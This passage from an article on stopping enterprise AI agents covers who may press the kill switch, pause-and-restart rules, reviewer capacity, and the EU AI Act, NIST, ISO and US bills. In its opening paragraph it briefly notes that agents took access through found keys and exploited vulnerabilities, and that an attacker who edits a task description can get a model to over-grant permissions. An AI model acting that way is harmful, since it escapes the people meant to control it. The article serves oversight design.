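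All of this evidence comes from one researcher's synthetic company, and real task descriptions are probably vaguer. An attacker who can change the description can also get the model to grant too much access. Even perfect permissions wouldn't stop an agent from using keys it finds or exploiting vulnerabilities, which accounted for most of the access in the 2026 incidents. Companies that limit access well will still need the switch, though less often.

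### Who may press the button

The people who can stop an agent often lack the information they need to decide whether to do so. A security team receives the alarms and can estimate the probability of harm, but the manager of the business process knows how much a stop would disrupt it. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, only the vendor may be able to end its process, while the customer controls the accounts the agent uses in the customer's systems. Pitre says no single provider can see every layer an agent touches, from the employee's computer to the network and the gateway.

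Suppose a vendor runs a company's booking agent, and the company's security team notices strange orders and disables the agent's account. This protects the company's own systems, but the agent may still be able to use outside services through the vendor's credentials. The vendor could end the process, but that would also stop work for any other customers who share it. A contract can settle this in advance by giving the customer the right to cut off access to its own systems at any time and setting a deadline for the vendor to end the process when the customer asks.

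MuleSoft, like Okta and CrowdStrike, leaves the final decision to a person with the right permissions. The customer still has to decide who that person is and what they should do if the process manager objects.

Help Net Security reports that JetStream's product links every agent to a named, accountable owner and keeps a timestamped record of the agent's actions. A named owner helps responders quickly find out what a stop would interrupt. But requiring the owner's consent to a stop would be risky, because the owner may be asleep or reluctant to interrupt their own project. It makes more sense for the owner to set $C$ and $L$ beforehand, and for the person on duty to apply the resulting threshold.

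A company can accept more needless stops if they are easy to reverse. It could let the person on duty pause any agent without asking, but require both the agent's owner and the security team to restart it. This follows the earlier principle that removing access and restoring it should need different credentials. It also protects the employee who decides, since a mistaken pause wastes an hour of work instead of a day's.

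A reviewer with too many cases can't exercise real control, so Zabolotnii's scheme checks the length of the queue, the reviewer's workload and the deadline before it counts human review as available. Each approval applies only to the exact version of the action that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if the order or the rules change before the action takes effect. OpenAI's new target similarly treats a missing answer as a reason to pause, since staff are to pause work if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes.

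Someone must also be able to explain the decision afterwards. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that proving what the agent did is one of the hard parts. Without that proof, the company can't tell whether the stop was needed, so it can't improve its estimate of $p$ for the next alarm.

### What laws and official frameworks require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

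The Act therefore requires a person who can stop the system, but it doesn't require the stop to be automatic or to work through the agent's identity. The phrase "safe state" matters for agents because stopping one halfway through a series of payments or database changes may leave things worse than letting it finish. An agent that sets shipping prices probably isn't a high-risk system.

These duties don't apply yet. When JetStream launched its switch on 27 July, it claimed that the Act "now requires" a way to bring high-risk systems to a safe halt, but an amendment that took effect the same day postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

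JetStream also cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It says that under both, organisations should be able to shut down AI that operates outside approved limits. Both are voluntary, although a customer or regulator may ask a company to follow them. NIST is still collecting comments on its separate agent identity project, which imposes no duties.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to SC Media, it would require developers to be able to slow or suspend a model, not just shut it down. Lieu hoped it would pass in 2026 and compared the requirement to crash tests for cars. A Senate bill announced in September would require an "emergency button", according to IT Brew. Its article, published after 28 September, described both bills as proposals.

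Because the House bill covers developers' models, it would not settle whether a customer or a software vendor may stop a single agent.

California is at an earlier stage. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September to set up an expert panel on AI safety. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems and study how the state could implement one.
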